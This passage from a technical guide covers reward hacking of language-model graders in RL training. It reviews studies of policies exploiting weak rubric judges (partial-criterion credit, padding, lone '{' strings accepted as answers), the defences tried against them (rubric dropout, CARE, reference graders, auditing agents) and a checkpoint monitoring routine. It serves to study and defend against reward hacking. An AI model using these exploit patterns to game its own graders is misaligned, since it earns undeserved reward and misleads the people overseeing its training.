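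The paper concludes that these judges "can be safely deployed" in training, based on their resistance to the master keys, their agreement with GPT-4o and with people, and their benchmark accuracy. None of those tests lets a policy search for a new weakness. Gupta and Joshi mention a process reward model that had withstood attacks guided by its own gradients, but a policy still learned to exploit it. They also note that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

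### Weak and strong rubric graders

Rubric exploitation is harder to spot than empty answers, because a policy can collect undeserved credit one criterion at a time in answers that look reasonable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as the grader and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

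GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a reference panel that never influenced training. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of several possible graders with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's answers. Each figure is a share of all verdicts, so a grader's three figures for each subject add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Verdicts | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
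|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, agrees with the panel | 92.1% | 82.9% | 61.9% |
| Medical, wrongly gives credit | 4.8% | 10.3% | 37.1% |
| Medical, wrongly refuses credit | 3.2% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Science, agrees with the panel | 92.1% | 75.8% | 67.5% |
| Science, wrongly gives credit | 5.5% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| Science, wrongly refuses credit | 2.4% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

The paper reports wrong credits and wrong refusals as shares of all criteria and calls them false-positive and false-negative rates, but a false-positive rate should be a share of only the criteria that an answer fails. The panel judged that the untrained policy failed roughly 70% of all criteria, so GPT-4o mini's false-positive rate was about 15% in medicine (10.3/70) and 28% in science. A grader that refused every criterion would have agreed with the panel about 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

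With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's reward rose less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then fell to 0.36. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close together.

Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. The weak grader's policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. (The paper says it lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss is about a fifth by its figures.) The strong grader's policy finished at 31.6%. Training with the weak grader was thus still much better than no training, at least on this benchmark.

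### The exploitation rate

To track undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. At each checkpoint, 25 steps apart, they calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria. If all three panel models reject four of them and disagree about two others, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count the two disputed credits as wrong.

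| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini, about two-thirds of the policy's newly earned credit was undeserved. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, didn't help, as the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

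The rate can rise even if the policy isn't finding exploits any faster. If undeserved new credits stay at 40 per checkpoint while deserved ones drop from 60 to 25, the rate rises from 40% to 62%. The rate also counts only new credits, so it doesn't measure how much of the total reward is undeserved.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel models scored 79 to 81, gpt-oss-120b scored 80, and GPT-4o mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel was no closer to the experts than the strong training grader, so its main advantage is that the policy never trained on its verdicts.

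Even that independence is limited, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes. If a policy learns a trick that fools both the training grader and the reference grader, both scores rise and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem, so people need to read some of the answers too.

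### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Nearly all fell into three groups of similar size. The table illustrates these groups using the encryption question.

| What went wrong | Share | Criterion | Explanation that gets credit |
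|---|---|---|---|
| Met only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Says encryption in transit is unconfirmed and suggests whom to ask | Says it is unconfirmed, but suggests nobody |
| Never made the required statement | 34.6% | Says the document covers only stored data | Describes how the firm encrypts stored data |
| Right topic, wrong claim | 29.4% | Says the document does not confirm encryption in transit | Explains why encryption in transit matters |

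GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of these errors was almost the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. The policy increasingly exploited weaknesses that were there from the start.

In the largest category, a third of all cases, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. The grader already had instructions to refuse credit unless the answer met every part, so repeating them is unlikely to help much. Splitting such criteria in two before training would probably work better, although nobody in this study tried it.

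### A warning sign without a second grader

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. As a substitute, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. The policy first sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then calculates how likely it would be to write those answers with the rubric in front of it, and how likely without it:

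gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.5 without the rubric and −1.2 with it, the gap is −0.3, which means each token is typically about 74% as likely without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, the answers it would write with it. Those answers are a good target, because even before training, the medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score it ever reached without it.

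In each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training reward kept rising until the end or very near it. Still, the practical benefit of stopping when the gap peaked was small. Across the three policy sizes, this lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the training reward's peak.

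Measuring the gap requires access to the policy's token probabilities. The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because its target is the set of answers that the rubric specifies.

### When the rubric is at fault

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a faulty rubric. An answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital. The grader applied the rubric correctly, so a better grader would give the same score.

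Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in the medical run with the strong grader. When the panel models compared answers from before and after training using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
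|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, and under 9% rewarded avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, much as o4-mini's medical answers had grown under OpenAI's additive rubric. Meeting more "include" criteria was associated with more false claims but not with a higher share of false claims, so the errors seem to have come mostly from making more claims.

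This evidence isn't conclusive, because the judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Their preference for shorter answers was therefore partly built in. No people compared the two sets of answers, so it is unclear whether patients or doctors would share the judges' preference.

The result casts doubt on HealthBench as a check on this kind of training. The same policy gained ten points there, but about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards responses for including something. On HealthBench prompts, the judges without rubrics again rated the trained policy lower overall, though only by 0.24 points.

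Training with a stronger grader still reduced the problem. The medical policy's score from GPT-5.4, which judged alone and without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o mini and by 0.95 after training with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. Fixing the rest of the problem requires different rubric criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria about what to avoid, but they didn't test this.

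### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper defence against a weak grader. At each training step, the code ignores a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is ignored. The code must score all rollouts for a prompt on the same criteria, or luck would affect which one scores highest.

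They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate benchmarks. These are its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
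| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half the criteria improved the late science score by seven points, but with further training the policy still fell 16.4 points from its best science score, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The paper's analysis suggests why dropout can only slow the decline. Averaged over many steps, dropout leaves a shortcut's advantage over other answers proportionally the same (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). It also adds noise, mostly to answers whose lead depends on a single criterion.

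Stopping training at the peak helps more than dropout. The best science checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. But detecting the peak requires a second grader or a signal such as the self-internalization gap. Dropout needs no extra grader calls and is useful protection for a run that may go on too long.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved Claude's scores at all three model sizes. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differ most, scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark late in training, below the 28.2 for the unmodified rubric.

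Neither version of dropout can supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Revising the rubric during training

*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) changes the grading criteria as the policy changes. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses the rubric to write a good answer to each prompt. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring rollout with that answer. If the rollout seems to exploit a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a veto, and any later answer that triggers the veto gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference between the two answers into a new or sharper criterion.

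In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy returned Python code. The judge added a veto requiring a broadcast script rather than a programming one.

The table compares this with fixed rubrics and with Online Rubrics, an earlier method that finds new criteria by comparing the current policy's answers with a reference policy's. All four runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

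| Rubric | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (levels passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.3 | 83.3 | 3.26 |
| Fixed, plus two general rules against exploits | 6.0 | 84.6 | 3.45 |
| Online Rubrics | 6.8 | 80.4 | 3.28 |
| CARE | 10.8 | 86.7 | 3.50 |

The two general rules provide much of the improvement on instruction-following and cost almost nothing, but the policy stops improving sooner with them than with CARE. In runs from the base version of the model, Li, Song and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the policy's answers with GPT-4.1's. The policy trained with a fixed rubric did best at around step 100 and then got worse. With the two general rules, the decline began after about step 220. With CARE, the policy was still improving at step 300, when it won 47% of comparisons. This test probably favours CARE somewhat, because CARE's new criteria come from comparisons with GPT-4.1's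 answers.

CARE depends heavily on having those good answers. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploits when the judge could see GPT-4.1's answer, but with only 67.1% when it couldn't. Revising the rubric without a good answer can be worse than not revising it. A version that only repaired exploits, without a good answer to compare with, scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 for a fixed rubric with the same base model. A mistaken veto is especially harmful because it gives a good answer no reward.

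Changing the rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret. With CARE, the reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, when prompts recurred under stricter criteria. A fall in reward may therefore mean that the rubric has improved. To measure whether the policy has improved, a team using this method needs a separate, fixed set of prompts and criteria.

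## Testing a grader before training and watching it during training

A team can find many of a grader's faults before training by having experts label a few hundred of the policy's answers and comparing the grader's scores with the labels. It may also be able to predict which fault the policy will exploit first. In a November 2026 study, a simple prediction was right in all 12 main runs in which a policy exploited its grader. But the policy's answers change during training, so the team also needs to keep checking the grader against a reference grader that the policy never trains on.

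### Labelling the policy's own answers

The answers labeled to test a grader should come from the policy being trained, because the grader's results on public benchmarks may not carry over. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, but 20th at picking the objectively correct answer.

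Including some answers from a stronger model also helps, since the policy should improve during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free grader that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The prompts should also vary in difficulty. The same grader rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

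Experts should label the answers without seeing the grader's scores or one another's labels. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians worked this way, and a fourth settled disagreements. The grader passed if its agreement score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if the score's 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is flawed because a smaller test gives a wider interval, which makes the condition easier to meet.

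Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench's labelled cases, mostly borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Rewriting ambiguous prompts should therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

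In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had two physicians independently judge the same 911 criteria, and they agreed on 75.6%. The researchers then settled the disagreements and compared nine model graders with the final labels. All nine agreed with those labels more closely (0.80 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the physicians had agreed with each other (0.76). This doesn't show that the models are better judges than physicians, because a review had removed individual mistakes from the final labels.

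When the grader and an expert disagree, the expert may be wrong, so a second expert should recheck those cases. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the grader and the first expert agree, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the grader's measured accuracy but never lower it.

### How many labelled answers are enough?

Suppose the policy answers 500 prompts once each, and the experts find 200 good answers and 300 bad ones. The grader then makes these errors:

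| Error | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a bad answer | 15 of 300 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Rejects a good answer | 20 of 200 | 10% | 7% to 15% |

The grader agrees with the experts on 93% of answers. Unlike that figure, its false positive and false negative rates show which way it errs. Together, the two rates give a J of 0.85.

A grader that accepts none of 100 bad answers in a test could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%, since a grader with that rate would get the same result with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. In general, when a test finds no false positives, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of bad answers, so 0 out of 300 lowers it to 1%. Even a small rate can produce many errors in training. A run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each produces 76,800 answers, and if half of them are bad, a grader with a 3% false-positive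 rate would wrongly reward more than 1,100.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Taking eight rollouts from each prompt would save the work of collecting more prompts, but errors on the same prompt are correlated. With the correlation of 0.53 given earlier for answer checkers, eight rollouts are worth only

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent answers

The interval for 15 errors in 300 would then run from about 2% to 13%. It's better to use one answer per prompt.

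An average false-positive rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 12 of the 15 false positives are among 40 very long bad answers. The grader then accepts 30% of the long bad answers and about 1% of the other bad ones, and a policy can easily learn to write long answers. Someone should read all 15 false positives and look for what they have in common.

### Does the grader rank better answers higher?

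OpenAI recommends taking answers that experts have ranked from best to worst and checking that the grader's scores follow the same order. Because GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, the answers in each ranking should share a prompt too. For the encryption question, a suitable set would be:

1. the right label with an honest explanation
2. the right label with an explanation that invents a data breach
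3. the wrong label

Ties are worth counting separately from reversals. If the grader gives the first two answers the same score, training does nothing to discourage the invention, but if it ranks the second above the first, training encourages it. A test of this kind gave Arunkumar and colleagues an early warning about the grader their policy later exploited.

### How often do judges contradict themselves?

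Running the grader several times on the same answers shows how much its scores vary by chance. Published results range from almost perfect consistency to very poor. At the top end, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 narrow yes-or-no criteria. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, regrading the same medical answers changed 7.3% of verdicts.

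Choosing between two answers of similar quality is harder. For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) deliberately chose closely matched answers and had two small OpenAI models compare each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict for that pair, and on one question 56% did. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chatbot conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

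An average score can stay steady while many individual verdicts change. Hisada and colleagues' main grader scored between 0.845 and 0.852 for agreement with physicians in three runs, even though 7.3% of its verdicts changed on regrading. GRPO depends on the individual scores, so it's worth grading each of the 500 labelled answers five times to measure the noise and see whether averaging several calls per rollout would help.

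A consistent judge can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest bias towards answers in a particular position and was among the worst at picking correct answers. Position bias doesn't affect a grader that scores one answer at a time, but a consistent preference for long or confident answers would.

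### Changed wording, padding and empty answers

Simple edits to the labelled answers can reveal such preferences without more expert work:

| Edit | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | no change beyond normal noise |
| Add true but irrelevant sentences | no increase |
| Reverse one important fact | a clear decrease |
| Substitute an answer to a different question | 0 |
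| Substitute nothing, a lone symbol or "Thought process:" | 0 |
| Substitute a bare claim that the answer is correct | 0 |

Testing with padded answers is necessary even for recent judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they used ordinary answers and a single set of instructions. One of those judges, GPT-4.1, rewarded padding in OpenAI's medical experiment.

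Each empty or meaningless answer needs its own test. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the November 2026 study, reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems. It accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% and almost never accepted any of the other strings. A test that left out "{" would therefore have made the grader look safe.

Rewording the grader's instructions is another useful check. When Yagubyan replaced the instructions with an equivalent version, the majority verdict changed in 5 of only 20 cases. If verdicts often change after rewording, the instructions probably leave too much open to interpretation.

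### Why a panel of judges adds less than it seems

Using several judges seems an obvious way to reduce these errors, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much of the benefit is lost when judges share the same mistakes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula used above for clustered rollouts then gives

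9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and on 5.1% of all items every judge was wrong.

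Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items that people disagree on. But the panel was also worth only two independent votes on RewardBench, which tests choosing the better of two answers.

A team can't know which judge is best without labelled answers, so it makes sense to pay for expert labels before paying for a panel of judges.

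### Predicting which flaw the policy will find

A flaw in the grader matters only if the policy gives answers that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* combines the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the grader accepts

Suppose each training step has 256 answers. One pattern appears in 0.5% of them and the grader accepts it 90% of the time, so it is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. Another appears in 3% and the grader accepts it 40% of the time, so it is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. The second pattern is likely to spread first, even though the grader rejects it at a higher rate.

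The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 training runs, which covered 14 patterns and seven judges. In each of those 12 runs, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of them, and the pattern the policy produced most often did so in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread, but that threshold may not apply to other training setups.

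All 12 of these runs used hard problems, which the original policy solved only once or twice in eight tries. A trick that the grader accepts gets the largest advantage on these problems.

Exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first better than it predicts whether the policy will exploit any. The original policy produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce them more often. In three control runs without this fine-tuning, no pattern spread within 300 steps. The study also used a small policy, mathematics problems and patterns that were already known. A larger policy might find other patterns.

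Blocking one pattern may not delay exploitation much. When the researchers added a rule rejecting the first pattern to spread, another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. After each fix, the team should recalculate exposure for the remaining patterns.

To estimate exposure, the researchers sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of the number in one training run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 answers, its true share is probably below 3/4,000, or 0.075%. In a step with 256 answers, its exposure would then be below 0.2 even if the grader always accepted it.

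### Planting flaws in a rubric grader

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a rubric grader to measure when a policy began to exploit them. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a particular feature in the answer. They tested four features, each on instruction-following and medical prompts, in eight training runs of Qwen3-4B. The table shows the step at which exploitation began.

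| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings and similar polite phrases | never | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed three-part format | 301 | never |

The features that spread earliest had been about as common in good answers as in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Self-praise had been more common in bad answers, so the rubric score discouraged it at first. A run that shows no problem after 400 steps may therefore still develop one later. The flaw can also leave a policy worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted flaw.

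Wang and colleagues then built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It found the exploitation in all six affected runs, and the better of its two versions estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also found all six cases but estimated the starting points less accurately. A simpler monitor, which looked at a few answers from one step at a time, missed three. The agent's advantage probably comes from comparing early answers with late ones, since a polite closing phrase looks harmless until it appears in most answers.

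The agent worked on complete logs after training, so the test doesn't show how soon it would raise an alarm during a run. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained exploitation.

### A routine for monitoring the run

Before training starts, the team should set aside a fixed set of prompts, choose a reference grader and decide how often to evaluate. Every 10 to 25 steps is reasonable, because exploitation can spread quickly. In five of Wang and colleagues' six affected runs, the use of the planted feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start. At each checkpoint, the team should:

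- Score the policy's answers to the fixed prompts with both the training grader and the reference grader.
- Read the 20 answers that the training grader scored highest, along with some that it accepted at random, and compare them with answers from the start of training.
- Record the average length and the share of answers that the training grader accepts. A sudden rise in either is a reason to read more answers.
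- Regrade about 50 old answers with both graders. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change hosted models without notice, and a change in the scores of old answers would reveal this.

Here is an invented example with 400 fixed prompts. It shows every fifth evaluation from a run with one every ten steps.

| Step | Training reward | Reference reward | Share accepted | Words per answer |
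|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 38% | 140 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 52% | 160 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 67% | 230 |
| 150 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 88% | 410 |

By the reference reward, step 100 is the best checkpoint and the policy has since got worse, even though the training reward is highest at step 150. There were early signs of a problem at step 100, because since step 50 the training reward had risen by 0.11 and the reference reward by only 0.03, while the answers had grown by more than 40%. That was a reason to read the answers but not to stop the run, since the reference reward was still rising.

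The fall of 0.07 by step 150 is too large to be chance. If the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the standard error of the average change is 0.3/√400, or 0.015, and the fall is more than four times that.

The team should choose its stopping rule before the run, so that nobody is tempted to explain away a bad result. With these numbers, a sensible rule would be to pause when the reference reward falls more than 0.03 below its best value so far. That is only two standard errors, so in a long run chance alone will sometimes trigger the rule, and the team should compare the current and best checkpoints again on new prompts. If the drop is real, the team should return to the best checkpoint and fix the grader before resuming training.

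Before anyone uses the trained model, experts should compare its answers to new prompts with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which. A reference grader and measures such as the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap cannot replace human judgement.

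## What a model grader costs and what it gains

A model grader may add a few percent to the cost of a training run or cost several times as much as the rest of the run. The cost depends mainly on the grader's size, the number of calls per answer and whether it runs on the team's own hardware. In published experiments that added a model grader to a rule-based checker, the average gain was usually under three points, and improving the rules first is often cheaper.

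### The bill for tokens

cost = prompts × epochs × rollouts per prompt × calls per rollout × cost per call

Each call costs its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price. A team that trains on 1,000 prompts for five epochs (passes through the data), with eight rollouts per prompt, has 40,000 answers to grade. If each call has 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, grading uses 60 million input tokens and 12 million output tokens.

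Prices change often, so the table uses round figures for illustration. The small judge costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, and the large one costs $5 and $25.

| Grading method | Calls | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 40,000 | $30 | $600 |
| Ten criteria in one call | 40,000 | $35 | $690 |
| Ten criteria in separate calls | 400,000 | $300 | $6,000 |
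| The same, with one-word verdicts | 400,000 | $153 | $3,060 |

The second row assumes that each extra criterion adds 50 input tokens. Separate calls cost far more because each one resends the whole answer. Some providers discount input that repeats the start of a recent request, so the criterion should come last, after the prompt and the answer.

Running fixed code costs almost nothing by comparison. Checking 40,000 answers by string matching takes seconds. Unit tests that take five seconds per answer would take about 56 hours on one processor core, which usually costs a few dollars.

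### Compared with the training run

Judge calls can cost more than the GPUs that train the policy. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to check each rubric criterion in a separate call. One training step on medical prompts had 256 rollouts and needed about 7,700 calls (30 per rollout), which used 11.1 million input tokens. The judge replied with a single word, so output cost very little.

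The table estimates the cost of 150 such steps, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and the judge prices above. It also estimates the cost of the TinyV experiment by Xu and colleagues if a judge had graded all 480,000 rollouts, using 1,500 input and 300 output tokens for each.

| Run | GPU-hours | GPUs | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdani and colleagues, medical | 758 | $1,500 | $425 | $8,500 |
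| Xu and colleagues, mathematics | 150 | $300 | $360 | $7,200 |

Xu and colleagues avoided a bill like this by hosting a 1.5-billion-parameter judge themselves and using it only on answers that had failed the rule-based check. The judge added 6% to the time per step, or about $17 at the assumed GPU price.

A hosted judge can also be cheap when its verdicts are short. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to compare 6,122 answers with their references. At that rate, 40,000 answers would cost about $86. Letting GPT-4o reason first raised the cost by 54%, while its accuracy rose 0.6 points on that test set and fell 0.3 points on a second. The smallest xVerify model took about 0.2 seconds per answer on one GPU, so 40,000 answers would take 2.2 GPU-hours and cost less than $5.

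### Waiting for the judge

Training can't update the policy until the rewards arrive, so a slow judge leaves expensive GPUs idle. Judging was the longest stage of a training step in every condition Yazdani and colleagues timed. When they halved the number of criteria, judging time fell by about 49% and total step time by 23.5% to 28.7%, which implies that judging took roughly half of each step. At that share, about $750 of the GPU bill for the medical run above would have paid for time spent waiting on the judge.

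Part of the delay may come from the concurrency setting, which is listed as eight. If that means eight calls ran at a time, each call took little more than a second, and running more at once would have shortened the wait, up to the provider's rate limit.

Training also slows when the grader reasons before scoring. Xu and colleagues trained a version of TinyV that writes an analysis before its verdict. Training with it took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71, and the results were about the same. Gupta and Joshi report that the reasoning judge Huang and colleagues added to their rules improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

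Grading takes a smaller share of the time when the policy writes long answers. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating rollouts can use 70% of the computing resources when answers may run to 16,000 tokens. For agents, a designer may want a reward after every action, which multiplies the calls to the grader. *PAIR* (2026) estimates that a judge would need about 107 GPU-hours to score 770,000 agent steps, while its own method, which reads the reward from the policy's internal activations, would take about two and a half minutes. Both estimates come from the paper that proposes the faster method, and they cover only running time, not the quality of the rewards.

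Much of the waiting is avoidable, because the judge can grade finished rollouts while the policy is still generating others. *RollPacker* (2025) reports speedups of 1.18 to 1.48 times from computing rewards this way. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a judge for computer-use agents, uses the same kind of overlap, but most of the remaining overhead was still time spent waiting for the judge.

### Failed calls

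In one medical step, rate limits blocked 739 of Yazdani and colleagues' calls. Their software sent the blocked calls to a second endpoint, so every criterion still got a verdict, but this required 11% more attempts.

A simpler setup might give a failed call a score of 0, which is worse than losing the data. If eight answers are equally good and one gets 0 because its call failed, that answer has an advantage of −2.65, and training strongly discourages it. Grading each answer with several separate calls makes this more likely. If 1% of calls fail and any failure sets the whole reward to 0, ten calls per answer will zero the reward for 9.6% of answers. It's safer to retry a failed call and, if it fails again, drop the rollout from its group.

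Timeouts need checking too. AWS sets the time limit for a custom grader on Amazon Bedrock to 3 seconds by default, which is plenty for a string comparison but often too short for a judge model that reasons. The maximum is 15 minutes.

### Hosting the judge

A team that runs its own judge avoids a provider's rate limits and model retirement dates, but the judge takes up GPU memory. RollPacker puts the judge and the policy on the same GPU, keeps at least half of the judge's weights in CPU memory, and moves them to the GPU as needed.

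For small models, one GPU may be enough. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the trainer, the policy's text generator and the judge shared one 96 GB GPU. The main runs had 300 steps of 256 answers and took 4.8 hours on average. At $2 an hour, each would cost about $10, including the judge. Runs in which the policy exploited the judge took only 2.7 hours because the exploits were short, so a sudden drop in step time is another reason to read the answers.

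### Which costs are likely to fall?

Token costs are the most likely to fall, because newer models often do the same work at a lower price. If the price of judging at a given quality fell tenfold in a year, the $600 job above would cost $60.

A team gets that saving only by switching to a newer judge, which it must then test because the new judge will make different mistakes. It must also test a replacement if a provider withdraws a judge mid-project. Rewards from before and after the switch are not comparable, so the team should also regrade its earlier checkpoints with the new judge.

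Expert labels are unlikely to get cheaper in the same way. If two experts each spend five minutes on each of 500 answers, they need about 83 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $8,300, almost 14 times the large judge's bill for one score per answer. The labels can be reused when the judge changes, and regrading all 500 answers five times with the large judge would cost less than $40. A fixed grader also needs labelled answers, so labelling isn't purely a cost of using a model.

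Training a new verifier takes even more labels. Chen and colleagues used eight annotators over 15 working days, even though GPT-4o had already labelled every answer twice. Using a published verifier avoids this labelling.

### What TinyV and xVerify gained

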